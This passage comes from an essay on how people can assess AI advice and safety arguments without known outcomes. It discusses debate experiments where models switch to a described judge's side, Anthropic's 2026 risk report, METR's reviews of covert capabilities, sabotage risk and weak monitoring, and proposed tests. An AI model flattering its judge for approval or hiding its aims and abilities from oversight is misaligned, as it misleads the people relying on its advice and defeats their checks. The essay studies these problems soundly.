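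They then described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's view and asked which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides without a description of the judge. Switching is a reasonable way to win a debate, so this does not prove that the models would do the same when asked for honest advice. It does show that siding with the judge is an easy strategy for an AI that seeks approval on questions without a right answer.

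Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates without playing a character. All four debaters won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared each debater's arguments for the two sides, it rated the ones *against* the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

The researchers think this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less encouraging explanation for the wins is that the judge, also a language model, may have shared many of the debaters' opinions, so a debater that defended its own view was often defending the judge's. The judge chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials on a question, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own opinion mattered a lot. The researchers acknowledge this influence and also that their way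 of measuring a model's beliefs is weak.

The quality ratings are a problem for anyone who grades advice by how well it is written. If an official asked the AI for a memo on each side and forwarded the better one, these ratings suggest it would tend to be the one the AI disagreed with. That would be a mistake only if the AI's own view was more likely to be right, and nobody can say whether it was on these questions. The study used no human judges, so people might rate the arguments differently.

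### A safety argument with no outcome

An expert review of a real argument shows how much checking an argument can achieve while the outcome is unknown. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Although people wrote this argument, not an AI, a reader is in much the same position as a minister with an AI advisor, because the other side knows more, has an interest in the answer and cannot point to a result.

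Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. Anthropic had seen its models misbehave, but not in ways it expected to cause catastrophic harm. Nobody has found serious misalignment in the models, and if they cannot hide it, that is good evidence that there is none. Other claims are that Anthropic would probably stop most kinds of harmful behaviour before they led to disaster, and that it has considered the main ways a disaster could happen.

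Much of this depends on claim 1. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If Anthropic's checks would expose such an aim 90% of the time and never raise false alarms, finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 0.5%. If the model hides its aim so well that the checks would expose it only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower her estimate only to about 4%. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that it may have underestimated covert capabilities. Anthropic also includes a review by Claude, but this is weak support because a model that was hiding something would have a reason to approve the argument.

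In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

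That last judgement is about the likelihood ratio and did not require knowing any outcome. If Anthropic could have written much the same report about more dangerous models, the report is weak evidence that these models are safe. A reviewer can often work this out by asking what each piece of evidence would have looked like if the conclusion were false.

The review also affects how long a reader should keep believing the conclusion. The next model may be safe too if the current ones are safe because of how Anthropic trained them, but if they are safe because they lack the necessary skills, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Two people who agree that the risk is low may therefore disagree about what to do next year.

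METR's reason has its own weakness because it also depends partly on claim 1: a model that could hide its aims might hide its abilities too. Limited capability is still easier to check than good intentions, since tests can show today what a model can do.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have checked every sentence of the published argument without discovering this. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The right of veto still makes a favourable review less reassuring, because readers might never see an unfavourable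 one.

METR's other reviews that year show how hard it is to improve on this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to sabotage its users' or developers' work. The reviewers agreed, but they thought several of the supporting claims were weak, and they relied partly on the weeks in which people had used the model without a major incident. Those weeks are a check on outcomes, but a weak one for rare disasters. If optimists put the chance of a catastrophe in a given year at 1% and pessimists put it at 10%, a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely if the optimists are right as it is if the pessimists are. Smaller incidents would be more informative, because they should happen more often if the pessimists are right.

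In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI automating research. By November, METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even so, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to decide how far to trust METR, which is again Goldman's problem of the novice and the expert.

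### Experiments that would come closer

Researchers could change one feature of the existing experiments at a time. They could run debates on the same questions with the same kind of judges, but let debaters show verified quotes in only half of the debates, to measure how much the quotes help. They could then replace some of the factual premises with forecasts whose outcomes are now known. This would still give only an estimate of how well judges assess strategic advice, but a better one than comparing separate studies allows.

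Researchers could also seal advice now and score it later. AI advisors would each write a recommendation, an argument and several dated forecasts, such as the reoffending rate two years after a reform. Judges would record how convinced they were of each forecast, and nobody could change anything afterwards. When the results came in, researchers could compare how convinced the judges had been of the forecasts that came true and of those that failed. Neither the AI nor the judges could have looked up the results, because they did not exist yet.

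The tournament shows how slow this would be. It took about three years to get answers to 38 questions, and we can learn little about a current AI model from one that is three years old. Sealed forecasts would be more informative about the judges, who change more slowly. They would also favour questions that can be answered soon, and the tournament's participants struggled to find such questions that bore on the long-term one. And a country that adopts a plan can check the forecasts for that plan, but not those for the plan it rejected.

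A lottery can fill that gap when a government can try a plan in some places and not in others. Suppose an AI recommends a change to probation in 40 districts, and officials rate its argument for each one. The government then makes the change in 20 districts chosen at random. If the districts with the most convincing arguments gain no more from the change than the others do, the officials' ratings did not predict where it would work. Si and colleagues tested research ideas in a broadly similar way, by having them carried out after reviewers had scored them. A lottery cannot test decisions that must apply to a whole country, such as signing a trade treaty.

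Researchers could get quicker results from old decisions. They could give an AI and a panel of judges the papers that a cabinet had when it made a decision, with the names changed, and compare their verdicts with what happened. The AI must not have read about the result, which rules out most famous cases. Researchers would also need to choose cases without knowing how they turned out. Disasters attract more attention than quiet successes, so an advisor who opposed everything would score well on a collection of well-known decisions. Even with cases chosen this way, some good decisions will have failed through bad luck.

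Researchers could test officials' judgement without needing outcomes by planting flaws in strategy papers. They could take 100 real papers, alter a figure or remove an unfavourable study in 50 of them, and ask officials which papers had a serious flaw. If the officials objected to 60% of the altered papers and 30% of the others, their objections would have a likelihood ratio of 2. That ratio might understate their skill, because some of the unaltered papers would have real flaws. It might also overstate their skill, because researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and an AI's remaining mistakes may be ones that neither group would recognise.
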